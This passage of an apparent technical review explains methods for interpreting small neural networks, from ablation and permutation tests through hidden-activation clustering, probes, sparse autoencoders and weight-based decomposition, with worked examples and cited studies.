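The test also misses any effect that the formula misses. In the gating network, the sum for a is exactly zero, so a would fail however many times we shuffled the targets. Mandel and Barnett (2023), in *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, use the average squared slope instead, so positive and negative effects cannot cancel. They shuffle one input at a time and retrain, so the other inputs keep their relationship to the target. This method assumes that the tested input is not correlated with the rest, and slopes can still miss a gate that has only two widely separated values.

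A companion test checks whether an input's effect is a straight line, the case in which a signed sum is safest. With 500 examples and a network of 40 hidden units, the test detected four kinds of curved effect between 86% and 100% of the time, and mistook a straight-line effect for a curved one 5% of the time.

A good null distribution comes from data in which only the relationship being tested has been removed. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* fits small circuit models to neural activity and tests whether their connections depend on that activity or only on the task. The control shuffles the neural responses between conditions but keeps each trial's inputs and outputs intact, so the models can still learn the task. If the models fitted to shuffled responses had the same connections as the original models, the task alone would explain those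 connections.

### Recent comparisons with ablation

Ablation means removing or scrambling a part of a network or its input and measuring the effect, so shuffling and retraining are both forms of it. Researchers still publish rankings based on weights. For example, *MOTGNN* (2025), another network for classifying diseases, adds up absolute first-layer weights to choose candidate biomarkers. Recent comparisons give reasons to doubt such rankings when no ablation supports them.

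The most direct test is by Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*. Their networks estimate four properties of a simulated group of brain cells from seven summary measures of its electrical signal. Some of the networks have a small added component, called a gate, that multiplies each measure by a learned number between 0 and 1. A sigmoid gate sets each number separately, while a softmax gate makes all seven add up to 1. Other researchers have read such numbers as importance scores.

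For comparison, they removed each measure in turn and retrained, using nine seeds. They recorded the fall in R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than the average. To score a measure's importance under a gate, they multiplied the learned number by the size of the measure.

| Measure removed | Fall in R² | Rank by ablation | Rank by sigmoid gate | Rank by softmax gate |
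|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between the ablation and gate rankings was −0.61 for sigmoid and −0.56 for softmax, and it was negative on average across the nine seeds even without total signal power. The two gates agreed with each other fairly well, at 0.64. Using the learned numbers alone weakened the disagreement with ablation to −0.30 and −0.21. So agreement between seeds, or between two similar methods, cannot replace ablation.

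Part of the disagreement could arise because the two methods test different things. Retraining without a measure shows whether the task needs it, while a gated network might rely on a measure that another network could replace. That could explain some of the smaller differences, but not the result for total signal power. Retraining without that measure lowered R² from 0.79 to about 0.58. The network with a sigmoid gate reached 0.79, which it could hardly have done without using total signal power, yet its gate ranked that measure last.

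A gate also differs from a sum of connection weights. Later layers can amplify whatever the gate reduces, much as rescaling a ReLU unit moves weight from one layer to the next. The result is therefore most worrying for formulas that use only the first layer. Learned weights do sometimes succeed. Deshmukh and colleagues cite TabNet, a network whose learned masks found the right inputs in artificial data, but also a comparison on the UCI Adult dataset in which learned masks and attention scores agreed little with KernelSHAP, a method that estimates each input's contribution to a prediction.

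*Shannon observables* (2025) reports a similar comparison for hidden units in ten networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, each with three hidden layers of five units. Removing each of the 150 units in turn showed how much accuracy was lost, which could then be compared with the size of the unit's weights, its activity and other measures. The activity measures did not consistently indicate the loss, because most units were close to fully on or fully off for almost every image.

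For small networks, computing time is rarely a reason to skip these checks. The 90 training runs by Deshmukh and colleagues took about five hours in total on a laptop.

### What to report with a ranking

A published ranking should include the formula, the corrections, the number of seeds and the ablation result. The earlier example sentence for letter and colour covers the formula and the seeds, but it should also specify that the formula weights each value by its frequency, and give the ablation result: "Shuffling the letters lowered accuracy from 100% to 12.5%, and shuffling the colours left it at 100%."

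A researcher who also makes a claim about the task should report the accuracy after retraining without each category. The report should list any categories the researcher combined because they were correlated, and any values that never occurred in training. When the weights and the ablation disagree, the researcher should base claims about reliance on the ablation and note the disagreement beside the ranking.

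## Reading hidden activations when single units have no names

Ablation can show that a network relies on a certain input, but not how the computation is divided among the hidden units. To study a code spread over many units, we can run the network on known inputs and record the activity of every hidden unit. With 80 hidden units, each input produces a list of 80 numbers, called its hidden pattern. We then compare whole patterns without interpreting any single unit.

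A hidden pattern is a point in a space with one dimension per hidden unit. The distance between two patterns is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, unit by unit. Reordering the hidden units, or flipping a sigmoid or tanh unit, leaves all these distances the same, so we can compare them between networks whose units do not match. (Rescaling a ReLU unit does change them.)

### NETtalk

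*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) uses patterns of hidden activation to study NETtalk, a network that turns spelling into speech sounds. Its input is a window of seven characters, each a one-hot group of 29 units, and its 26 output units represent the sound of the middle letter. It has 80 hidden units and 18,629 adjustable numbers, made up of 18,320 weights and a threshold for each of the 309 units.

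Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed a network that correctly produced 95% of the sounds in the 1,000 most common English words. About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given letter. A few units were easy to name, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities.

They therefore averaged the hidden patterns for each of 79 letter-to-sound pairs, such as *c* with its hard sound, and applied hierarchical clustering. This method starts with each average in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one remains, forming a tree. In NETtalk's tree, the main branches completely separated vowels from consonants. Vowel pairs with the same letter tended to be grouped together, while consonant pairs were grouped more by how similar they sound.

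Two more networks with different random starting weights produced the same hierarchies, apart from some details, although their weights were completely different. Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not find units in different networks that did the same job. The code therefore recurred across seeds only in the distances between patterns.

Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, doubts that such trees reveal much about a network. Finch and Chater had found meaningful groups of words without a network, by clustering counts of which words occur near each other in ordinary text. Their groups closely resembled those Elman had found in the hidden activations of a network that predicted the next word. Thornton concludes that the clusters mainly describe the training data.

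NETtalk's main split, between vowels and consonants, may simply come from its output code. The code has units for high, medium and low vowels, which are almost never on for consonants, so the designers had already built the distinction into the targets. Agreement between seeds cannot rule this out, because all three networks had the same targets. A better check is to cluster the inputs, the targets and an untrained network's hidden patterns in the same way, and look for groups that appear only in the trained network's hidden patterns.

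### Exception words in the wrong group

Averages can also hide what happens to individual words. In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria tested several methods on a network similar to NETtalk but larger, with a 13-letter window and 300 hidden units. About 30 would have been enough, but Bullinaria wanted a network that could withstand damage. It learned to pronounce all 2,998 words in its training set, including irregular ones, and got 98.8% of a set of made-up words right.

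Clustering the averages gave sensible groups again. But when Bullinaria clustered 72 individual words containing the letter *i*, *give* was grouped with *gibe*, which has a long vowel, and *pint* with *tint*, which has a short one. The tree reflected the rule that a final *e* lengthens the vowel before it, but did not show the exceptions that the network had also learned.

An invented example with five hidden units shows how this can happen. Suppose the output for the short vowel has a weight of 10 from the first hidden unit, zero from the others, and a bias of −5:

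| Word | Hidden pattern | Total input to the short-vowel output |
|---|---|---|
| give | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 5 |
| gibe | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | −5 |
| tint | 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 5 |

*Give* is at distance 1 from *gibe* and 2 from *tint*, so clustering joins it to *gibe*. The output groups *give* with *tint* instead, because it depends only on the unit in which *give* and *gibe* differ. Clustering counts every hidden unit equally, whatever its outgoing weights.

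Bullinaria's network also showed little clustering. The distances between the 72 words averaged 3.8, with a standard deviation of only 0.8. With so many dimensions, the points had spread out almost evenly.

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the patterns vary most, so that a reader can plot the first two or three and ignore the rest. The first two directions separated vowels, consonants and silent letters, but *give* was still in the wrong group. The first three accounted for only 24% of the variation, and only 38% in a network with 30 hidden units. Multidimensional scaling, which arranges the points on a page so that the order of their distances changes as little as possible, did slightly better, in that it tended to move the exceptions to the edge of the wrong cluster.

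### Directions that separate meaningless groups

Discriminant analysis finds the direction in hidden space that best separates groups the researcher has chosen, such as words with a long *i* and words with a short *i*. Bullinaria scored each direction by the share of the spread along it that came from the difference between the groups, with 1 as a perfect score.

With 160 words, the score was 1.0000 both for the real groups and for two groups to which Bullinaria assigned the words at random. With all 511 training examples, the real groups scored 0.98 and random groups 0.61, but the direction for the real groups still failed on new words that the network pronounced correctly.

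Bullinaria next tried 14,766 words and made-up words. The score fell to 0.83 and the groups overlapped heavily. Adjusting the direction in small steps removed the overlap, but the words closest to the new border were not the ones for which the network's output was borderline. The same procedure could also separate randomly assigned groups, except in a network with 30 hidden units.

A counting rule explains most of these results. A linear rule multiplies each hidden activity by a number, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. For N patterns over K hidden units, the share of all yes/no labellings that some linear rule reproduces is at most

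share = (1/2^(N−1)) × Σ_(k=0 to K) C(N−1, k)

where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N−1. The share reaches this limit unless the patterns have special alignments, such as four points in one plane. The limit is 1 as long as N is no more than K + 1. It falls to one half when N = 2(K + 1) and soon afterwards is close to zero.

With 300 hidden units, a linear rule can therefore reproduce any labelling of 160 words and more than 99.99% of the labellings of 511. It can reproduce practically none of the labellings of 14,766 items, so the random groups that Bullinaria separated probably came from a smaller set. With 30 hidden units, a linear rule can reproduce only half of the labellings of 62 items.

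The encoder's three-unit code is small enough to count completely. Its eight letters sit at the corners of a cube, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label the corners "yes" or "no". A linear rule can reproduce 104 of them:

| Letters labelled "yes" | Labellings | Readable by a linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 or 7 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 or 6 | 56 | 24 |
| 3 or 5 | 112 | 48 |
| 4 | 70 | 14 |
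| Total | 256 | 104 |

The encoder's outputs use only eight of these labellings, the ones that pick out a single letter. As with the vowel output described earlier, a linear rule can pick out A and E in 360 of the 840 possible codes. A reader looking for a "vowel direction" would therefore find one in about 43% of encoders, although no output depends on the distinction between vowels and consonants. A successful readout shows that the label can be recovered from the code, but not that the network uses it.

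### Random labels as a control

Researchers who study language models call a readout of this kind a probe. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) turned the comparison with random labels into a standard procedure. They give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, then train a second probe on those labels. The first probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus the second probe's accuracy on the random ones. In one test, probes trained on a layer of the early language model ELMo and on a random baseline identified parts of speech with similar accuracy, but selectivity was much higher for ELMo.

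Random labels can be too easy or too hard to learn for reasons unrelated to the question being studied. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb but always has the same label in a control task, so the best strategy is to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a randomised model instead of a trained one. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends on the hidden activations as well as the probe.

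The choice of which labels to shuffle in the control also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states would lead to success. A probe could score well just by detecting a state's position and predicting that position's usual success rate. One control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main analysis still scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

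If a probe is much more accurate on real labels than on shuffled ones, its accuracy can't be explained by an ability to fit any labels. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes that tracked whether a count was odd or even were at least 99.97% accurate, while those trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%. Whether the model uses the information a probe can read is a separate question, as *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. To answer it, a researcher has to change the hidden activity and check whether the output changes as predicted, as in the test of the nationality unit described earlier.

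### Projecting onto the output weights

Bullinaria got a faithful picture by using directions the network already had. The weights into an output unit define a direction in hidden space, and projecting a hidden pattern onto it gives that unit's total input, apart from the bias.

Bullinaria plotted the *i* words by their total inputs to the short-vowel and long-vowel outputs. *Give* and *pint* now fell on the correct sides of the border, as they had to, because the network pronounces them correctly. The plot is useful for showing how far each word lies from the border. The closest words were mostly exceptions (such as *pint*), regular words with irregular neighbours (such as *hive*), and words with two pronunciations (such as *wind*).

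The plot also shows that discriminant analysis had made the groups too compact, with a score of 0.83 instead of 0.72. Once a word's total input pushes the sigmoid close to 0 or 1, increasing it further makes almost no difference, so training does little to make the groups compact. Two identical directions are at 0° to each other, and unrelated ones are at about 90°. In the 300-unit network, the discriminant direction was at 113° to the true one, and the adjusted direction was at 63°. With 30 hidden units, the angles were only 24° and 3°.

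Bullinaria tested the picture further by damaging the network, shrinking all the weights and thresholds by the same factor. The points drifted along roughly parallel paths, and those that started near a border tended to cross it first. As a result, most of the errors were on rare exception words, which the network began to pronounce as if they were regular.

This method works only on a hidden layer that connects directly to the outputs, and it is simplest when each output unit stands for one thing. NETtalk represents each sound as a pattern over several output units, so no single direction stands for a sound.

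### How much each hidden unit contributes

A projection adds up the effects of all the hidden units. Contribution analysis, which Sanger proposed in 1989, keeps them apart. As Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, explain it, the contribution of hidden unit j to output k is

contribution = h_j × v_jk × s_k

where h_j is the unit's activity, v_jk is its outgoing weight, and s_k is 1 if the output should be on and −1 if it should be off. A positive contribution pushes the output towards the right answer. Sanger's reason for multiplying activity by weight was that a large weight has little effect if the unit is barely active, and high activity has little effect if it passes through a small weight.

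Sanger applied the formula to a small version of NETtalk and got a three-dimensional table of outputs, hidden units and inputs. A slice for one output shows which hidden units that output depends on, and a slice for one hidden unit shows which outputs that unit affects. Sanger then ran a principal component analysis on each slice.

Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks in which some connections bypass the hidden units, so hidden activations account for only part of the output. They trained three such networks to compare the sum of two numbers with a third number. In all three, the main components of the contributions separated "greater", "less" and "equal". They also found that multiplying by s_k can obscure a solution, and they point out that a network has no access to the target when it produces an answer. Bullinaria instead uses the sign of the output's total input, which matches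 s_k whenever the answer is right.

Contributions also depend on which state of a sigmoid unit counts as "off". Before the multiplication by s_k, flipping the unit shifts its contribution to an output by the same amount for every input, and the output's bias compensates. The difference between the unit's contributions for two inputs doesn't change, so it is safer to interpret.

Dividing a hidden unit's contribution by the output's total input shows how much the output depends on that unit. Suppose three hidden units contribute 6, −3 and 2, and the bias adds −1, for a total of 4. The first unit's ratio is 6/4 = 1.5. If a unit's ratio is above 1, removing it reverses the sign of the total, here from 4 to −2, and so changes the answer. In the eight-letter encoder constructed earlier, each active hidden unit contributes 20 to a total of 10 at the correct output, a ratio of 2, so removing any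 one of them makes the answer wrong.

Bullinaria reports that, in the smallest networks that could do a simple model's task, every input pattern depended on at least one contribution with one of these ratios above 1. With more than 150 hidden units, no pattern did. Bullinaria found it worrying that a reasonably robust network needs tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units. The result also means that removing units one at a time from a large network may change nothing, even though the units are essential as a group.

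### Combinations as overlapping regions

Hidden patterns can also show how a network represents several things at once. In *Intersecting regions*, Wiles and Ollila (1992) trained an encoder with 12 inputs, 20 hidden units and 12 outputs on simple scenes. Each scene had two locations, each either empty or holding an object in one of three shapes and one of three colours. That makes 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 possibilities per location and 10² = 100 scenes.

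Wiles and Ollila used discriminant analysis to find a region of hidden space for scenes containing something red and another for scenes containing something blue. Scenes with one red and one blue object lay where the two regions overlapped. A different projection of the same patterns showed overlapping regions for the shapes. A code like this doesn't need a separate region for every combination when a new property is added. Adding a background that is either blue or green would double the number of scenes to 200 but could require only two more regions.

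The 20-unit network also had separate regions for scenes with no objects, one object and two objects, although no output had to count them, while a network with eight hidden units did not. Wiles and Ollila suggest that spare dimensions can preserve differences that the task doesn't require, which fits Bullinaria's results. The separation is less surprising given that the number of objects is the number of shape units that are on in the input, and the network has to reproduce those units at its output. The "no objects" region contains only one scene, so the separation of the 18 scenes with one object from the 81 with two is more informative. Testing randomly assigned groups of the same sizes would show how easily that separation could arise by chance.

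### Do relations between categories recur?

NETtalk's trees looked alike in three networks, but trees are hard to compare precisely. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, used a numerical method by Laakso and Cottrell that lists the distances between all pairs of hidden patterns in each of two networks, then calculates the correlation between the two lists. The method works even if the networks have different numbers of hidden units. Townsend added a second comparison that uses only the average pattern for each category, to test whether the same categories are similar in both networks.

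Townsend trained networks to recognise people from two sets of photographs, one of 10 people and one of 15. The correlations below are averages over all pairs of networks:

| Hidden units | Photographs | All patterns | Category averages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 25 | 10 people | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 5 to 25 | 15 people | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| 80 | 10 people | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 80 | 15 people | 0.88 | 0.82 |

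The smaller networks were accurate, but they had almost nothing in common in how they placed one person relative to another. Their overall correlation is high because every network places pictures of the same person close together. The smaller set has eight pictures of each person, so 280 of the 3,160 pairs show the same person. If all the networks have in common is that those 280 distances are short, the correlation can reach 0.83 when the remaining variation has a standard deviation of about an eighth of the gap between short and long distances.

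Like the encoder, these networks only had to tell the categories apart, so the task did not determine which people should be neighbours and does not explain the agreement between the larger networks. A large hidden layer may roughly preserve the distances between its inputs even with random weights, so that pictures that are similar as inputs stay similar. Comparing untrained networks with 80 hidden units would test this.

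Townsend also trained networks to sort colour samples by hue, lightness or saturation. Category averages correlated at 0.92 to 0.98 between networks with the same task. Across all patterns, networks that sorted the same samples by different properties correlated at only 0.07 to 0.57, so the task clearly affected the code. The distances between category averages also correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with those in a standard system of human colour judgements.

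Part of that match was already present in the input, as we would expect from Thornton's argument. The category averages of the raw light measurements correlated with those of the hidden patterns at 0.76 to 0.88. The comparison for five hues is also coarse, because Townsend placed the hues evenly around a circle. The ten distances between them therefore take only two values, one for neighbours and one for the rest.

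Townsend then looked for similar agreement in the weights. O'Brien and Opie had trained a network with three hidden units to recognise three colours, and found that the weights into each hidden unit resembled the average light spectrum of one colour. When Townsend trained networks on five colours, some units in those with five hidden units showed this resemblance. Townsend found no clear resemblance in networks with two, three, four or 25 hidden units, even though the hidden patterns of five-colour networks agreed closely across this range of sizes.

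## Later methods for finding features in trained networks

Most comparisons of hidden patterns start from groups that a researcher already has in mind, such as long and short vowels or the people in a set of photographs. Since about 2022, researchers have put more effort into methods that also find the groups. These methods look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents in one unit or in a pattern across several. Researchers built most of these methods for language models, whose hidden units they usually call neurons, but it is easier to see what the methods can and can't find in a network small enough to check by hand.

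### More features than hidden units

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) proposes an explanation for neurons that seem to have several unrelated meanings. A network with more features than hidden units can still represent them by giving each feature its own direction in hidden space and letting the directions overlap. The paper calls this superposition.

Their toy network compresses a list of features into fewer hidden units, then tries to rebuild the list using the same weights in reverse:

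x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x holds the strengths of the features, W the weights into the hidden units, and b the output biases. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains the idea with five concepts in two neurons, and that case is easy to work out. We give the features A to E directions 72° apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon, each with a length of 1.20. With output biases of −0.45, the outputs are:

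| Features on | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers it perfectly. If A and C are active together, they cancel each other and B turns on instead. In Astral Codex Ten's example of this mistake, a network with "dog" and "heart" active might respond as if it had received "apple".

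Whether the mistakes matter depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five features is on in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then 98% of the inputs with any feature on have only one on. If each is on in half of inputs, only 16% do, and two hidden units are far too few.

Superposition makes weights harder to read. The weights into the first hidden unit are 1.20, 0.37, −0.97, −0.97 and 0.37, so the unit responds to all five features and can't be accurately named after any one of them. Adding up the products of incoming and outgoing weights also gives a connection of 0.45 from A to B's output, although nothing in the task relates A to B. The bias hides this connection when only A is on. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, calls weights the most natural parts for a global description of a network,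 because they give the direct effect of one unit on another in every context. It identifies superposition as the main reason they are hard to read directly.

There is good evidence for superposition in at least one part of language models, the output layer. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore examined this layer in models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, every token (a word or piece of a word) was represented, and the overlaps shrank in proportion to one over the layer's width. Unrelated directions would behave this way, since their average squared cosine in m dimensions is 1/m. But some overlap is unavoidable in a layer that has to represent tens of thousands of tokens in a few thousand dimensions, and finding it there doesn't show that individual neurons mix unrelated meanings.

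The eight-letter encoder is an extreme case. It stores eight items in three hidden units, and because two letters never occur together in training, interference does not increase its error.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are overlapping directions, a reader needs a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the hidden patterns of the first. The procedure is:

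1. Run the original network on many inputs and record the hidden pattern h for each.
2. Choose a number of features, usually much larger than the number of hidden units.
3. Calculate each feature's activity from the hidden pattern, a_m = ReLU(e_m · (h − c) + b_m), where c is a fixed starting point.
4. Rebuild the pattern by adding up directions of length 1, each multiplied by its feature's activity: ĥ = c + Σ_m a_m d_m.
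5. Adjust c and all the e_m, b_m and d_m to reduce |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ_m a_m.
6. Look at the inputs that activate each feature most strongly, propose a name, and test it by changing the feature's activity in the original network.

The first term in step 5 measures the error in rebuilding the pattern. The second penalises total activity, which favours explaining each pattern with a few features. The number λ sets the balance between them.

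In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Anthropic's announcement of the work, stored on Longterm Wiki, describes one neuron that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The autoencoder produced many features that were much easier to name than the neurons. In 2024 Anthropic reported the same result for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model already in public use.

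### A sparse autoencoder on the eight-letter encoder

The hidden patterns of a binary 8-3-8 encoder are the eight corners of a cube. Suppose we train a sparse autoencoder with eight features on them. If the starting point is the centre of the cube, where all three activities are 0.5, each corner is 0.87 away. One feature per letter, pointing from the centre to that letter's corner, rebuilds every pattern perfectly with a total activity of 0.87.

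Six features would also be enough, one for "unit 1 on", one for "unit 1 off", and so on. Each letter would then need three features at 0.5, or 1.5 in total, so the penalty is lower with the eight letter features. When the starting point is the centre, no other set can give a lower penalty, because rebuilding a pattern from directions of length 1 takes a total activity at least equal to the pattern's distance from the starting point.

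So the autoencoder recovers the eight letters but no attributes that they share. It does this for all 840 codes, so finding the eight features doesn't help a reader identify which code the network learned. If we allowed only six features, the autoencoder could use one for the on state and one for the off state of each of the three hidden units. Each feature would then be active for four letters, and a reader who tried to name those groups would again be naming arbitrary splits.

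A missing attribute does not show that a code is arbitrary, because an autoencoder can miss attributes that are there. If a network's three hidden units cleanly carry nationality, generation and branch of the family, each with two values, its hidden patterns are the corners of the same cube. With eight features, the penalty again favours one feature per corner, such as "English, older, first branch", so no feature stands for a single attribute. To tell this network from the letter encoder, the reader has to compare the splits with the task or with other seeds.

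The autoencoder also ignores how the network uses a hidden pattern. In the encoder with an added vowel output, the codes of A and E differ in one unit, and the vowel output depends on that closeness. A shared vowel feature would need an activity of 0.71, plus another 0.5 to tell the two letters apart, so separate features for A and E still need less activity. Even with only seven features, the autoencoder would not favour merging A and E over eleven other pairs of letters that are just as close. Clustering put *give* with *gibe* for the same reason. Transcoders, a related method, learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input, so they take more of the computation into account.

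### Features in untrained networks, and other limits

An untrained encoder already gives each letter its own hidden pattern, because the random weights differ from letter to letter. An autoencoder could find features for single letters in these patterns too, at least for letters whose patterns lie on the outside of the cloud. Those features would come from the one-hot inputs, not from training.

The same problem appears in full-scale language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. An automated scoring system rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Text has many recurring properties, and random weights presumably preserve enough of them for an autoencoder to pick out. A high interpretability score is therefore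 weak evidence about what training produced, and comparisons should include an untrained network. The result doesn't show that the features of trained models are illusory.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes wider disappointment by 2024 and 2025. Teams that mapped the same model got different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Attempts to use features for practical tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. Neuronpedia (2026) hosts *AxBench*, a comparison of ways to steer a language model, in which even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders.

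Another objection is that a feature need not be a straight direction. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* collects cases in which related values lie on a curve, such as days of the week and months of the year arranged in loops. An autoencoder would tend to split such a loop into several features and lose the order. Chan's small encoders also formed circles, but the order around them was arbitrary, while the days of the week have an order that a task can use. A loop in hidden space is therefore worth checking against other seeds before anyone interprets which values are next to each other.

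Adler and colleagues object that even a successful autoencoder leaves much of the computation unexplained. A diagram of its features can show which ones influenced others on a particular input, but not how they depend on one another across all inputs, what function the network computes, or how the network computes it. The autoencoder is also a second trained network, with errors of its own. They propose analyzing the original network's weights instead.

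### Codes in the signs of weights

Adler and colleagues look for patterns of signs that run across several hidden units. They call the set of units that a feature uses the feature's code, and the network combines the feature's inputs separately at each unit in the code.

They introduce the method with a network built by hand, which computes three ANDs. One of them is "x₃ and x₆". Both inputs have a weight of 1 to hidden units 4 and 10 and a weight of zero to every other unit. At each of the two units, the network computes

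h = ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1)

which is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. On a printout, the columns of weights for x₃ and x₆ are identical. That is how a reader can tell, without running the network, that the two inputs belong together.

Overlap between codes creates false alarms. Suppose "x₂ and x₄" uses units 4 and 7, and "x₃ and x₆" uses units 4 and 10. If only x₂ and x₃ are on, unit 4 comes on although neither AND is true, but units 7 and 10 stay off. An output can't always detect a false alarm by adding up a code's units, though. If x₂, x₃ and x₄ are on, unit 4 reaches 2 and unit 10 stays at 0, so their sum is 2, the same as for a genuine "x₃ and x₆". Longer codes make the two cases easier to tell apart. If each code had four units and the two codes shared only one, a genuine "x₃ and x₆" would add up to at least 4 and this false alarm to 2.

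Adler and colleagues report that training produces something like the hand-built solution in several small networks with one hidden layer. They extracted the codes and the computation entirely from the trained weights, both for formulas that join ANDs with OR, such as "(x₃ and x₆) or (x₂ and x₄)", and for a one-dimensional version of a vision task. The patterns were much more common than chance would produce. As formulas grew, the networks could no longer fit codes with little overlap, and accuracy broke down.

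This is a useful answer to the problem of arbitrary codes. The choice of units 4 and 10 for x₃ and x₆ is arbitrary, and a network trained from another seed would probably use other units. The two columns should still match, because the task requires the network to combine those inputs. A reader can therefore find the relationship between inputs in the weights even if retraining changes which units the network uses. Rescaling the ReLU units also doesn't affect sorting by sign.

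In the letter encoder, the same reading recovers each letter's code from the signs of its three weights. There is nothing to group, because no two columns match.

In *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026) turn binary patterns into explicit rules, although they run the network to collect the patterns. Their small example computes "exactly one of x₁ and x₂". Hidden unit x₃ turns on if at least one input is on, and x₄ only if both are. The patterns (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) for a "yes" are 1010 and 0110, so the rule for "yes" is that x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 and exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1. Such rules identify a class only if no input from another class produces the same pattern. For the letter encoder, they would only restate each letter's code.

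Researchers are also finding ways to read the weights of language models with little or no data. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) project a neuron's weights onto the model's vocabulary, giving each token a number. They observed that when a neuron has one coherent meaning, these numbers have high kurtosis, which means a few extreme values dominate the rest. Their method, ROTATE, uses kurtosis to separate the meanings mixed in a neuron without running the model on any text.

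Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. In the letter encoder constructed earlier, each hidden unit has outgoing weights of +20 to four letters and −20 to the other four. Their kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value. Combining the three units in different proportions raises it to 2.33 at most. By this measure, no direction in the hidden layer singles out a few letters, as we'd expect when every unit splits them in half.

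*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) finds neurons in GPT2-Small that respond to the surrounding text, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The method needs only the weights and one "calibration text", which supplies information about the input but doesn't have to activate the neurons it reveals.

### Splitting the weights into components

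Parameter decomposition looks for parts of the weights themselves. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed dividing a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. A component can span many hidden units, so the method doesn't depend on individual units being meaningful.

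For a matrix of weights, the simplest component is one list of numbers multiplied by another:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

The list v_c determines which inputs activate the component, and u_c determines what it adds to each hidden unit. One obvious way to divide the letter encoder is to make each letter's three incoming weights a component. The network then needs only A's component for a red A or a blue A. This gives eight components for eight letters, the same result as the sparse autoencoder, for the same reason.

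The method is more helpful with weights that training did not change, such as those from the unused green unit. The green component is unnecessary on every training example, so a reader would see that it plays no part in the trained behaviour.

The 2025 work recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, including ones with superposition, but its procedure took a lot of computing and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), by Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, made the procedure more robust. It estimates how much each component matters for each input, then shrinks the unimportant ones by random amounts and requires the output to stay the same. It worked on toy networks only slightly larger and more complex than the earlier ones. Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that he expects parameter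 decomposition to be most useful for the attention parts of language models, with other tools for the rest.

### Training with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also train a network to have fewer connections to untangle. OpenAI's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025) describes small language models trained with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For simple tasks, the researchers removed the parts of a model that the task didn't need and examined the circuit that remained. The circuit for deciding whether to close a Python string with a single or a double quotation mark, for example, was small enough to follow connection by connection. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

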